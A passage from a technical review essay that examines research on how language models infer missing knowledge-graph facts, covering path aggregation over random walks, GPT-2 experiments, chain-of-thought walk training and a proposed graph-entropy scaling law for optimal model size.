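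Even the corrected version assumes much of what the account is meant to explain. The prompt for a missing triple never occurs in the training walks, so a perfect fit to them does not determine the model's answer. Writing that answer as a mixture over rules is therefore an extra assumption about how the model generalises. The mixture also takes its endpoint probabilities from the graph, which assumes that the model has learned every relevant fact exactly and can differ from the aggregate only in how it weights the rules.

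The inequality also guarantees only that similar rule weights give similar answers, so mixtures with very different weights can still give the same answers. Suppose "neighbour of, then located in" and "neighbour of, neighbour of, then located in" both lead to X with probability 2/3 and to Y with probability 1/3. An aggregate that uses only the shorter rule and a model that uses only the longer one give identical answers, although they share no rules. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the divergence "reflects how LM assigns probabilities to possible logical rules". For two mixtures that meet the conditions, a large divergence would show that the rule weights differ by at least that much, but a small one would be little evidence about the rules.

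Because the temperature is low, $P_w$ can put nearly all its probability on one answer. When it does, $\mathrm{KL}[P_w,P_{LM}]$ is close to $-\log P_{LM}$ of that answer, so it measures how much probability the model gives the aggregate's top choice and is barely affected by how the model ranks the other answers.

### What the account predicts

The scoring formula doesn't depend on the proposition, and it has testable consequences. Most basically, a model can infer a missing triple only if some path from its head to its tail follows a rule with a positive weight learned from other pairs. For an entity without such a path, like Madagascar in the previous section, the softmax gives each of the graph's 227 entities a probability of 0.4%. If a model confidently and correctly placed Madagascar on its continent, it would be using something other than paths.

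Support grows with the number of paths if the number of neighbours stays the same, because for a single rule the formula measures the share of walks, not their number. If A had 30 neighbours, 20 of them in X, the score of X would still be 1/3, as it is with two out of three, although a statistician would trust the larger sample more. An experiment that adds supporting paths therefore has to remove other edges, or the score will change less than the number of added paths suggests. Paths that follow a different rule contribute a separate term.

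Support falls as the number of branches grows, because each step divides the probability among all the neighbours. If each of A's three neighbours gains ten unrelated facts, each linking it to a further entity, the scores of X and Y drop from 1/3 and 1/6 to 1/18 and 1/36, and the odds of X over Y fall from 17 million to 1 down to about 16 to 1. If the mixture is instead rescaled to sum to one, the odds stay at 2 to 1. One could tell the two formulas apart by adding irrelevant facts to the training text and measuring whether the model's confidence falls.

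Branching weakens long rules most. With ten neighbours per entity, one three-step path has a probability of 0.001. At weight 1, that path multiplies its endpoint's odds by only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. A long rule in a dense graph therefore needs either a large weight or very many paths.

Longer training walks should help at first because they contain more three-step chains per triple of training text. A one-step walk is a single triple and contains no chain. A longer walk of $L$ steps contains $L-2$ chains, or 0.33 per triple when $L$ is 3, 0.6 when it is 5 and 0.9 when it is 20, so most of the benefit should come from the first few added steps.

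Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues also expect very long walks to hurt, because they bring in more triples unrelated to the relation between two given entities and eventually make any two entities about equally likely to occur on the same walk. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which doesn't contain $L_{max}$. Each step depends only on the current node, so a three-step stretch from a given entity has the same distribution late in a walk as at its start. Longer walks do change where the stretches begin, since they tend to drift from the uniformly chosen starting points towards entities that many edges lead to.

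The formula implies that if many of the longer rules are unreliable, the unweighted aggregate should get worse as the maximum rule length $N_{max}$ grows, because it counts every rule in full, whereas the weighted aggregate can discount the unreliable ones.

Like path ranking, the account gives a rule the same weight for every head entity. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues suspect that language models learn weights that also depend on the head. The mixture in Proposition 2.1 already allows this, since its rule probabilities depend on $e_1$ in the main text, although in the appendix the aggregate's rule probabilities depend only on $r$. Head-dependent weights would make the account more realistic but harder to refute, because with a free weight for every rule and every head, the formula could reproduce almost any ranking of the entities that different rules reach.

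### Paths in the text or paths in the graph

As worded, the hypothesis is that the model aggregates paths "seen at pre-training time", but the formula sums over all paths in the graph that follow the rule, whether or not any training walk took them.

With unlimited training walks at least as long as the rules, the two readings would coincide, because every path would eventually appear. Covering every path is realistic in a small graph but not in a large one. If each of the 14,505 entities in FB15K-237 had 21 outgoing edges, about the average number of triples per entity, there would be about 134 million three-step paths. A million training walks of ten steps contain eight million three-step stretches, so they could cover at most 6% of the paths. An inference may need only one of its paths to occur in the text, but the two sums would still contain very different terms.

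The readings disagree outright about concatenated paths:

| How the training text presents "A neighbour of B" and "B located in X" | Support for X, counting paths in the text | Support for X, counting paths in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Both in one sequence | Yes | Yes |
| Each in a separate sequence | No | Yes |
| Only one of them anywhere | No | No |

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues rely on the first reading when they discuss training on single triples. Because such data contains no reasoning paths, they infer that longer walks are important for enabling reasoning. But $S_w$ has the same value whether the model is trained on single triples or longer walks, because the graph is the same. The second reading more easily explains their finding that models trained on walks shorter than three steps reach non-trivial accuracy on three-step inferences.

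The follow-up by Wang, Tan and colleagues describes the hypothesis as aggregating walk paths "sampled from the knowledge graph". Since they train only on single triples, the hypothesis can apply to their experiments only if it includes paths that never appear whole in the training data. For path writing, by contrast, *ALPINE* counts a target as observably reachable from a node only if some training sequence with that target includes the node somewhere after the sequence's first node.

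The first reading also has a difficulty. To learn that "neighbour of, then located in" supports "located in", a model has to connect two-step paths with direct edges between the same entities. In the country example, a walk ends when it reaches a continent, because continents have no outgoing edges. A single walk therefore cannot contain both the path from A through B to continent X and the direct edge from A to X. The two may appear together by chance when several walks are packed into one chunk, but otherwise the model has to combine evidence from separate sequences to learn the rule. Restricting the hypothesis to observed paths limits which chains a model can use, but it does not explain how training connects separate pieces of text.

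Telling the readings apart requires testing on held-out entities. If a model counts paths in the graph, as the graph reading holds, it should infer missing relations as easily for held-out entities as for any others. Karmim and colleagues object that the 2024 experiments did not strictly separate training entities from test entities. The failures they found on held-out entities are evidence against the graph reading for two-hop questions, but not necessarily for edge completion.

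## Comparing trained models with path aggregation

To compare the formula with a real network, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter design that OpenAI published in 2019, from random initial weights, so it learned only from their walks. Each entity and relation was a new token, so the names carried no clues. They trained on five knowledge graphs and tested the models on triples missing from the training graph.

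They used the versions of these graphs that Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2017) had prepared for *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer*. That paper introduced MINERVA, a program that learns by trial and error which edges to follow from the head of a query to its answer.

| Graph | Subject | Entities | Relations | Triples | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Countries and world regions | 272 | 2 | 1,158 | 24 |
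| UMLS | Biomedicine | 135 | 49 | 5,216 | 661 |
| Kinship | Members of the Alyawarra, an Australian people | 104 | 26 | 10,686 | 1,074 |
| NELL-995 | Facts from web pages | 75,492 | 200 | 154,213 | 3,992 |
| FB15K-237 | Facts from Freebase | 14,505 | 237 | 272,115 | 20,466 |

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues give 227 entities for Countries, probably because they transposed two digits. They used the dataset's hardest version, in which the correct answer is always three steps away, for example from a country to a neighbour, to the neighbour's subregion, and then to the region that contains it. With only 24 test queries, each answer changes the accuracy by about four percentage points.

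### Divergence on two small graphs

Computing the probabilities of long paths is slow, so Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues measured the KL divergence only on Countries and UMLS. For each graph they trained models with maximum walk lengths $L_{max}$ from 1 to 10. They also computed the weighted and unweighted aggregates, $P_w$ and $P_s$, with maximum rule lengths $N_{max}$ from 1 to 10. They then averaged the divergence between each aggregate and each model over the test queries. For comparison, they included $P^*$, which is uniform over the correct answers, and $P_u$, which is uniform over all entities.

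On Countries, the divergence between the weighted aggregate and the model drops suddenly when $N_{max}$ reaches three, then levels off. Models trained on longer walks are closer to the weighted aggregate. As $N_{max}$ grows, the unweighted aggregate moves steadily further from the model and becomes less accurate. This fits the prediction that unreliable long rules hurt an aggregate that counts every rule in full. On both graphs, the weighted aggregate is generally closer to the model than the unweighted one, which Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues take as evidence that the model has learned which rules matter more.

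The drop in divergence at three steps is weaker evidence of path aggregation than it looks. The aggregate can reach the correct answer only with rules of at least three steps. Suppose a model gives 90% to the correct answer and 0.1% to some wrong one. If the aggregate puts all its probability on the correct answer, the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.9)=0.15$ bits. If it puts all of it on the wrong one, the divergence is about 10 bits. Neither number depends on how the model found its answer, so the divergence should fall at three steps for any accurate model, including one that uses no paths.

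The gap between the two aggregates is also hard to interpret. Both use a temperature of 0.01, but the regression can scale all the weights up or down, and doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the temperature. The weighted aggregate could therefore be closer to the model partly because its probabilities are better spread out, even if the relative sizes of the weights were uninformative. Fitting a separate temperature for each aggregate would remove this advantage.

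On UMLS, the weighted aggregate changes little once it includes rules longer than three steps, and the unweighted one follows a similar trend. To explain this, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues found the path length with the most valid paths for each relation in the test set. These lengths averaged 3.14, while the lengths to which $P_w$ gave its largest weight averaged 2.75. They conclude that three steps is probably a good rule length for many relations.

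The 3.14 is puzzling because UMLS has about 39 triples per entity, so the number of paths between two entities should multiply roughly 39-fold with each added step. A peak near three probably comes from limits on the search or from a strict definition of "valid". The levelling off may also have a simpler cause, which is that the end of a walk in such a dense graph soon depends little on its start. Longer rules then add similar amounts to the scores of equally well-connected entities, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of a softmax.

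Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues also infer that the model's distribution is flatter on UMLS, where many rules are similarly useful. Their evidence is that $\mathrm{KL}[P^*,P_{LM}]$ is smaller than $\mathrm{KL}[P_u,P_{LM}]$ on UMLS and larger on Countries. But this suggests the opposite, because a completely flat model would have zero divergence from $P_u$ and a positive divergence from $P^*$, so $\mathrm{KL}[P^*,P_{LM}]$ would be the larger of the two, as they found on Countries.

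An obvious alternative to path aggregation is that the model learns how often each entity appears as the tail of a relation, regardless of the head. Neither reference distribution covers this. Toutanova and Chen came close to an embedding model's score on FB15K-237 using little more than these frequencies. If they were nearly as close to the model's distribution as $P_w$ is, the low divergence would be little evidence that the model uses paths.

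### Where the model beats the aggregate

The trained model was generally at least as accurate as the weighted aggregate and much more accurate than the unweighted one. On Countries, its accuracy approached that of the weighted aggregate as the training walks grew longer. On UMLS, it was more accurate than both aggregates throughout, and both aggregates did best with rules of at most two steps.

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues think the model outperforms the aggregate, $P_w$, because only the model's rule weights can depend on the head entity. If so, the model is also a path aggregator.

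However, a more accurate model must differ from the aggregate on some queries, and an average divergence doesn't show how the model handles those queries. It could be using better rule weights, or it could be scoring entities from their embeddings without following any path.

MINERVA's results make embeddings a serious candidate explanation for GPT-2's advantage over path aggregation. On UMLS, Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that DistMult, an embedding model, ranked a correct answer first for 91.6% of queries, compared with 72.8% for MINERVA and 64.3% for Neural LP, which learns weighted rules. On the hardest version of Countries, the area under the precision–recall curve (100 for a perfect ranking) was 95.1 for MINERVA, 92.2 for Neural LP and 15.8 for DistMult, although another embedding model, ConvE, reached 86.0. GPT-2 outperformed path aggregation on UMLS, where embeddings beat path-following,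 but only matched it on Countries, where path-following did best.

This doesn't rule out head-dependent rule weights. However, MINERVA trailed the embedding models on UMLS even though its choices already depend on the entities along its path. There may be other reasons for that, such as failing to find good paths during training.

Comparing mistakes would separate the explanations better than comparing averages. If GPT-2 gave the same wrong answers as path aggregation far more often than an equally accurate embedding model did, the overlap would be hard to explain without paths.

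### Training walks from one step to twenty

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues trained models on all five graphs with maximum walk lengths of 1, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20. Accuracy rose sharply between 1 and 5, and on most graphs it peaked at a longer length and then fell slightly. The rise fits the count of three-step chains per training triple, which goes from 0 at length 1 to 0.6 at length 5, and only to 0.9 by length 20. The evidence for the later decline is weaker. Countries has only 24 queries, so the slight drop reported there between 10 and 20 can hardly be more than one or two answers.

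Longer walks might help the model by showing it which entities are close together in the graph, even if it learns no rules. *Graph Optimization Foundation Model* (2025) describes an older method, Node2Vec, which treats nodes as tokens and walks as sentences. Node2Vec learns a vector for each node from the nodes that appear near it on walks, so nodes from the same part of the graph get similar vectors. GPT-2 could learn vectors like these while learning to predict the next token. Walks of five steps would then work better than single triples because they put more of an entity's surroundings into one passage. The model could place a country on the right continent because the country's vector resembles its neighbours' vectors.

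Models trained on walks of fewer than three steps still answered some of the three-step Countries queries. This is hard to explain if models aggregate only observed paths, but some of the correct answers may be guesses. There are only a handful of world regions, and if there were five equally common ones, a model that had learned only to answer with a region would be right about one time in five.

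How the researchers pack walks into chunks also matters. Suppose a chunk holds 1,000 tokens, close to GPT-2's usual maximum. With walks of length one, each triple takes five tokens, including its full stop and separator, so the chunk contains about 200 triples drawn at random. Countries has 1,158 triples, so any particular triple has roughly a 16% chance of being in the chunk, and any particular set of three has a chance of about 1 in 250. Over a long training run, the three parts of a chain would often appear in the same context, even though no single walk contains them all. On FB15K-237 the chance for a set of three is below one in a billion, so success with single triples there would be much better evidence that the model joins facts from separate sequences.

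*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that these models had learned to follow three edges in general. It also used the smallest GPT-2, but with questions that state every relation in the chain. The number of training questions needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. With only enough data to learn two hops, accuracy on three and four hops was no better than random guessing. The Countries graph is easier because many parallel paths lead to few possible answers.

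The test triples are unseen, but their entities appear in training. On UMLS, an entity appears in about 77 triples on average, and the paths that support a test answer may well appear whole in the training walks. The experiments therefore show that a model can supply a missing edge between two familiar entities, but not that it can do so for a held-out entity. Testing that would require keeping some entities out of all walks longer than one step. Karmim and colleagues made the equivalent separation for two-hop questions, and so did Zhang and Chen, who kept a whole graph of 500 entities out of the composed sentences. A standard transformer correctly answered at most 1.2% of the questions about that graph.

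### Recombining worked solutions

In the second half of the study, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues apply the idea to chain of thought, using the graph they built from worked solutions. Each node is a cluster of similar reasoning states, and there are 100 clusters by default. A walk copies a few steps from one solution, jumps to a step in the same node and continues from there. The experiments test only whether training on such walks improves answers.

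The nodes tend to group steps by their role in a solution. One node found in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, contains first calculations, such as how many shells Ben collected or how many oranges Emily sold. A node that often follows it contains multiplications that use such a result. A walk can therefore switch from shells to oranges halfway through. The combined text keeps the order in which kinds of step usually occur, but it may not be a valid solution to any problem.

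The researchers trained each model on walks for 500 steps, then fine-tuned it on the original questions and solutions for 2,000 steps. They fine-tuned the comparison models for 2,500 steps, with no walks. All training used LoRA, which saves computation by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. The tests covered three maths datasets (GSM8K, AQUA and SVAMP), StrategyQA (whose questions need several facts), and logical deduction puzzles, for which GPT-4 had written the training solutions. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without walks, then with them.

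| Model | GSM8K | AQUA | SVAMP | StrategyQA | Logical deduction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 24.8 → 26.1 | 31.4 → 33.9 | 56.4 → 60.3 | 54.2 → 56.3 | 50.7 → 51.6 | 43.5 → 45.6 |
| Yi 6B | 32.2 → 33.1 | 37.0 → 39.8 | 65.8 → 67.0 | 65.8 → 70.0 | 62.2 → 63.3 | 52.6 → 54.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.8 → 28.5 | 30.0 → 34.6 | 53.3 → 55.8 | 58.4 → 63.7 | 55.3 → 56.1 | 44.8 → 47.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.1 → 41.2 | 35.0 → 37.4 | 66.4 → 69.0 | 69.5 → 71.2 | 55.7 → 57.7 | 52.7 → 55.3 |

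The walks did better in all twenty comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance. Some of the individual gains are too small to be strong evidence alone. For example, Llama 2 7B gained 1.7 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 27% has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

The benefit depends on the number of training steps and nodes. The researchers varied both on Llama 2 7B and the three maths sets, where the average without walks was 36.7. With 100 nodes, the average was 37.1 after 200 training steps on walks, 39.6 after 500 and 36.3 after 1,000. With 500 training steps, it was 37.3 for 10 nodes, 37.1 for 50, 39.6 for 100 and 36.7 for 200. Only the combination of 500 steps and 100 nodes raised the average by more than 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that longer training overfits the abrupt changes of subject in the walks, and that their datasets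 are too small to fill 200 nodes with closely matching reasoning steps. If they chose 500 steps and 100 nodes based on test accuracy, the Llama 2 7B results overstate the benefit, but this would be less of a concern for the other three models.

The best maximum walk length was 10 for AQUA and GSM8K, whose solutions average 4.79 and 3.72 steps, and 5 for SVAMP, whose solutions are shorter, averaging 1.36 steps. Multi-step walks always beat one-step walks. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues see the same pattern on the knowledge graphs and count it as support for path aggregation.

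It would be a stretch to get from these gains to a weighted sum over paths.

The walks show the model the same solution steps in new contexts, which could help by discouraging it from memorising whole solutions or by giving it practice in the usual order of steps. A useful control would join steps at random, without matching their nodes. The ten-node setting is closest to this, since each node must mix many kinds of step, and it gained only 0.6 points. That is some evidence that the matching matters, but the 200-node setting should match steps even more closely, and it gained nothing.

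### Later training on graph walks

No one seems to have published a replication of the divergence test. Researchers have done much more work on training models on walks, an idea older than the path-aggregation hypothesis. In *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*, Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri (2023) taught T5 models a set of facts and then trained soft prompts, which are learned vectors added to the input, on random walks over those facts. The prompts led the models to turn a multi-hop question into a path ending at the answer. The method substantially improved the larger models, of up to 11 billion parameters, but a smaller one did worse with the prompts than with ordinary fine-tuning.

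Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test on natural text in *Synthesize-on-Graph*. They linked entities that occur in the same paragraph of a news corpus, followed the links from one article to another, and had GPT-4o-mini write a connected narrative from the paragraphs along each path. Each narrative ended with a question and a step-by-step answer. They then continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this text and tested it, without access to the articles, on 1,000 questions that each draw on several articles.

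Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.1% when the synthetic text was 4.5 times as long as the corpus. Training on the original articles alone made the model worse. Text that compared pairs of entities, with no path between them, raised accuracy to 62.6%, so part of the gain doesn't depend on paths. Text from paths alone raised it to 72.9%. The difference between these two results can't be attributed to walks alone, because GPT-4o-mini worked out the connections and wrote the reasoning into the training text.

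Unlike on the knowledge graphs, longer paths did not help. At 4.5 times the corpus size, one-hop paths gave 74.0%, two-hop paths 71.9% and three-hop paths 69.3%. At nine times, an equal mixture of one-hop and two-hop paths reached 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for three-hop paths. Jiang and colleagues suggest that few reasoning questions need more than two hops. This fits the idea that the best path length depends on the task, but three-hop text may also be worse because it is harder to write a coherent story about loosely related paragraphs.

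Other work also recombines solution steps. *CogAtom* (2025) extracts small units of reasoning from maths problems, samples paths through a graph of them, and turns the paths into new problems. It removes very general nodes such as "equation substitution" and refines each path for logical consistency, which addresses the abrupt jumps in the 2024 walks. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (2025) links similar steps across 3,340 solution templates, but it searches this graph when a question arrives and gives the model the resulting template, so the model doesn't have to learn the paths in training.

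Many recent graph models also receive the walks as input. *Toward a Graph Foundation Model* (2025) runs several walks from a node and feeds them to a transformer as one sequence. *Flock* (2025) and *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) use sampled walks to predict missing links, including in graphs whose entities and relations are all new. On one such graph, FB-25, both have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.404, compared with 0.388 for Ultra, an earlier model. On another, WK-25, *Flock* scores 0.280, *To Learn is to Wander* scores 0.288, and Ultra scores 0.316. These results show that walks contain useful evidence about missing links, even for unfamiliar entities. A language model that answers from its parameters doesn't receive walks as input, so it must have stored whatever it needs during training.

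*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also uses one token per entity and relation, but it trains on separate triples, so no training example contains a chain. Its graphs have 32,768 entities and its smallest model has 0.66 million parameters, so the model's capacity limits what it can store and infer.

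## How many parameters a knowledge graph requires

A model can infer a missing edge only if its parameters store the information that implies it, so the model's size should matter as well as its training text. In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) proposed a law that predicts the best model size for a given graph from one number, which they call the graph search entropy. The 2026 version, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, adds two theorems. The law did well on the one real graph they tried, but the theorems give it little support, and it is doubtful that the entropy measures how hard inference is.

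### Graphs grown from rules

The researchers' program first draws random rules of two to four steps, and no relation may help to imply itself. The rules determine which relations can meet at an entity. For example, an entity in the middle of "neighbour of, then located in" has an incoming "neighbour of" edge and an outgoing "located in" edge. Each permitted combination is a node type. Entities then join the graph one at a time. Each gets a node type and a few edges, preferably to entities that already have many edges of the same relation. This preferential attachment produces a few hubs and many sparsely connected entities, as in real knowledge graphs. (In the published code, the preference is an option that is off by default.)

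At intervals, the program adds edges that the rules imply. These are the deducible triples, and the rest are atomic. In the standard setting, the training set has 100,000 triples about 10,000 entities, with 100 relations and 50 rules. Half of the triples are deducible.

The models use the Llama architecture and have from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Entities and relations have random numbers as names, which the models read character by character, so no entity has an embedding of its own. Each of the 10,000 training steps uses 1,024 triples, so a model trained on 100,000 triples sees each one about 100 times.

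Each of the 1,000 test questions offers ten tails, and the one correct tail follows from the training triples by a rule. The researchers also compute the test loss, the average of $-\log P_\theta(e^t\mid e^h,r)$ for the correct tail.

### When larger models do worse

On FB15K-237, the test loss falls and then rises as the models get larger, while the training loss keeps falling. Accuracy drops slightly for the larger models. Wang, Tan and colleagues conclude that a model with too many parameters memorises the training triples and reasons less well as a result.

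The test loss may have risen only because larger models fit the training text more closely. Say A has three grandchildren, and the training triples name two of them. A model that fits the training text perfectly gives each of those two a probability of 1/2 and leaves nothing for the third, which is the test answer. If a small model gives the third grandchild 1%, the loss on that question is 6.6 bits. If a larger model gives the third only 0.01%, the loss is 13.3 bits, even if it infers family relations just as well. The ten-option test avoids this problem by leaving out the other correct answers. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence that inference suffers, but it was slight.

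The training also used no weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small and can discourage memorisation. Weight decay might flatten the right-hand side of the U.

In the 2025 version, the optimal model size is the one with the lowest test loss. The 2026 theorems instead define it as the smallest size whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest. Suppose models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 million parameters reach losses of 3.00, 2.52, 2.50 and 2.60. The optimal size is 4 million parameters by the 2025 definition, but 2 million by the 2026 definition with $\epsilon=0.05$.

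Theorem 3 states that this optimal size converges as training continues. It uses each model's lowest loss so far, so a model isn't penalised for overfitting later. It also assumes that every model below the optimal size stays outside the tolerance by some fixed margin, however long it trains. After enough steps, the model of optimal size should be inside the tolerance and all smaller ones outside.

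The proof has a small gap because the loss of the model of optimal size might approach the edge of the tolerance without ever reaching it. A larger model would then be the smallest adequate one at every finite step. Requiring the final loss to be strictly inside the tolerance fixes this. Even then, the theorem does not give a sufficient number of steps or the optimal size, and it does not imply that larger models do worse.

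### What changes the optimal size

The researchers varied one property of the graphs or the training at a time, as far as possible.

| What varied | Optimal model size | Best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Shrinks, then stable from 4,000 steps | Unchanged |
| Triples, 10,000 to 100,000, with 10,000 entities | Grows | Improves |
| Rules, 5 to 50 | No clear change | Best at 20 |
| Relations, 10 to 100 | Grows | Improves |
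| Deducible share of the triples, 0.1 to 0.9 | Grows, then levels off | Improves, then levels off |
| Entities, 1,000 to 10,000, with ten triples per entity | Grows | Worsens |

Using the same number of training steps for every graph could distort the comparisons between them. In 10,000 steps, a model trains on each triple about 1,000 times if the graph has 10,000 triples, but only about 100 times if it has 100,000. Since less training also makes the optimal size larger, part of the increase in optimal size with the number of triples might come from fewer repetitions. However, the optimal size for a graph with 100,000 triples was already stable at 4,000 steps, or about 40 repetitions, so this effect is probably small. A modest shift could still go unnoticed, because each model is roughly twice the size of the previous one.

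The way the graphs were built makes the result for rules less surprising. In that experiment, the code always used 50 rules to decide which relations could meet at an entity, and the researchers varied only how many of those 50 could produce deducible triples. The graph's underlying structure was therefore much the same whether there were 5 rules or 50.

More relations helped even when no rule used the extra ones. Wang, Tan and colleagues think the extra relations make it easier to tell real rules from accidental correlations. Another possibility is that each relation then has fewer plausible tails, which makes wrong options easier to eliminate.

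### Graph search entropy

To combine these effects in one number, the researchers measured how uncertain a walker's path through the whole graph is. They used the maximal-entropy random walk, which *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) defined for graphs whose links all run in both directions. This walk chooses each step so that all paths of the same length between the same two endpoints are equally likely, rather than choosing equally among the neighbours.

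Let the adjacency matrix $A$ have a 1 wherever an edge runs from entity $i$ to entity $j$, and 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ and the matching eigenvector $\psi$ satisfy $\sum_j A_{ij}\psi_j=\lambda\psi_i$. The walk moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$S_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\lambda}\,\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_i}.$$

The maximal-entropy walk favours entities from which many long paths continue. The number of possible paths grows by a factor of about $\lambda$ with each step, so no walk can produce more than $\log_2\lambda$ bits per step on average. The maximal-entropy walk reaches this limit.

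Wang, Tan and colleagues then add an entropy for the relations. They add up the probabilities of the edges leaving $i$ with relation $q$ to get $S^r_{iq}$, and they average over entities with weights $\rho_i$, the share of time the walk spends at each one:

$$H^r(G)=-\sum_i\rho_i\sum_q S^r_{iq}\log_2 S^r_{iq}.$$

The graph search entropy of a graph with $N_e$ entities is

$$H(G)=N_e\big(\log_2\lambda+H^r(G)\big).$$

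In a graph of three entities, A, B and C, with links in both directions between every pair, every row of the adjacency matrix has two ones, so $\psi=(1,1,1)$ and $\lambda=2$. The walk moves to each neighbour with probability 1/2, so its entropy is 1 bit per step. If the edges from A to B, B to C and C to A have the relation "clockwise", and the reverse edges have the relation "anticlockwise", each entity has one outgoing edge of each relation. $H^r$ is therefore also 1 bit, and the total is $3\times(1+1)=6$ bits.

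But the relation adds no uncertainty here, because once the walker has chosen to go from A to B, the relation can only be "clockwise". The entropy of two dependent choices is the entropy of the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second, which here is $1+0$ bits. The formula counts the same choice twice, and the correct total is 3 bits. If several relations link the same two entities, the relation adds some uncertainty, but the formula still overstates it unless relation and destination are independent.

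The measure also doesn't depend on whether the graph follows any rules. In the triangle, two clockwise steps always lead to the same place as one anticlockwise step, so "clockwise, clockwise" is a perfect rule for "anticlockwise". If the labels on A's two outgoing edges are swapped, the rule holds only for B. The graph search entropy is still 6 bits, because each entity still has two outgoing edges with different relations. In any graph, swapping relation names separately at each entity could destroy every rule without changing the entropy.

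Real knowledge graphs raise further problems because their edges have a direction. In the family graph from the first section, with edges from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, every walk ends at C within two steps, so the largest eigenvalue is 0 and its logarithm is undefined. Larger graphs usually contain loops, which avoids this problem, but the share of time a walk spends at each entity still needs a different formula. Burda and colleagues show that, for edges that run in both directions, this share is $\psi_i^2$ if the squares sum to 1. *Generalized optimal paths and weight distributions* (2020) warns of difficulties when edges have a direction. For that case, *Phase space maximal entropy random walk* (2024) gives a product of two eigenvectors, one for each direction of travel.

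Wang, Tan and colleagues print $\rho_i=\psi_i/\lVert\psi\rVert^2$, without the square on $\psi_i$. In the triangle, this formula gives the correct 1/3 for each entity when $\psi=(1,1,1)$, but 0.58 when the same vector is rescaled to length 1. In a uniform graph with 10,000 entities, a vector of length 1 would make the relation term 100 times too large. The missing square may be only a misprint, but if the calculations omitted the square too, the reported number of parameters per bit would be wrong.

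Multiplying by the number of entities assumes that one rate describes the whole graph, but the maximal-entropy walk can spend nearly all its time in one dense region. Burda and colleagues found this even on a regular grid after removing a few per cent of its links. Suppose a graph has one group of 1,000 entities with ten links each, another of 9,000 entities with two links each, and only a few links between the groups. The formula would apply the dense group's rate to all 10,000 entities, so its first term would be $10{,}000\times\log_2 10\approx 33{,}000$ bits. Calculating the term for each group separately and adding the results would give about 12,000 bits.

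### The linear law

Despite these problems, the graph search entropy predicted the optimal size fairly well. Across the synthetic graphs, a straight line relating the two accounted for 85% of the variation in optimal size ($R^2 = 0.85$). The optimal size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of entropy. The line also came very close to the optimal size observed for FB15K-237, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

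That check is useful because FB15K-237 has three times as many triples as the largest synthetic graph, but it covers only one graph. Larger graphs also tend to have more entropy because the formula multiplies by the number of entities, so one should compare the fit with predictions from the numbers of entities, triples and relations alone. The number of triples can't fully explain the optimal size, which also grew when only the number of relations changed.

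### Why 0.008 bits and 2 bits do not compare

From the figure of 124 parameters per bit, Wang, Tan and colleagues conclude that a model can reliably reason over only 0.008 bits per parameter. They contrast this with the 2 bits per parameter that *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reported for memorised facts. In slides for a March 2026 talk, Xinyi Wang concludes that reasoning requires far more data than memorisation. The memorisation figure is about 250 times the reasoning figure, but the bits measure different quantities in each.

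Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and counted the bits needed to specify the randomly chosen facts. A birth city chosen from 200 takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. They used each model's loss to estimate how many of these bits it had stored, then divided by the number of parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times. Graph search entropy instead measures the uncertainty of moving around a graph whose edges are already fixed.

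The difference is large even for one graph. Take 10,000 entities, each with ten outgoing edges that have different relations and lead to random entities. The largest eigenvalue is 10, so the graph search entropy is

$$10{,}000\times(\log_2 10+\log_2 10)\approx 66{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

The optimal size is about 8.2 million parameters at 124 parameters per bit, if the fitted line passes through the origin. But specifying the tails of the 100,000 triples takes $100{,}000\times\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 1.3 million bits. That is 0.16 bits per parameter, and the gap to 2 bits is about 12-fold. If half of the triples followed from the others, the model would have to store about half as many bits, or 0.08 per parameter, and the gap would be 25-fold. Most of the 250-fold difference is therefore due to the choice of entropy.

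The remaining gap is not a reliable measure of how many extra parameters reasoning requires either. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate how much a model can store, whereas Wang, Tan and colleagues look for the size with the lowest test loss, and a model of that size may be storing less than it can.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, made a fairer comparison by measuring memorisation and inference both in bits. They trained small models on questions about the relatives and other attributes of up to 250,000 fictional people. If a model can use one store of facts for both steps of a two-hop question, it needs only one copy of each fact. But a transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so it may need a second copy in later layers for the second step. A model that memorises every two-hop answer separately would need about 17 times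 as much storage, because the questions had 17 possible first relations.

The results best fitted a capacity of 2 bits per parameter with each fact stored twice, which suggests that implicit two-hop inference doubles the storage required. The estimate is rough, because models in comparable runs with one-hop questions stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter. Edge completion could require more storage than this, since the model also has to discover which rule to use.

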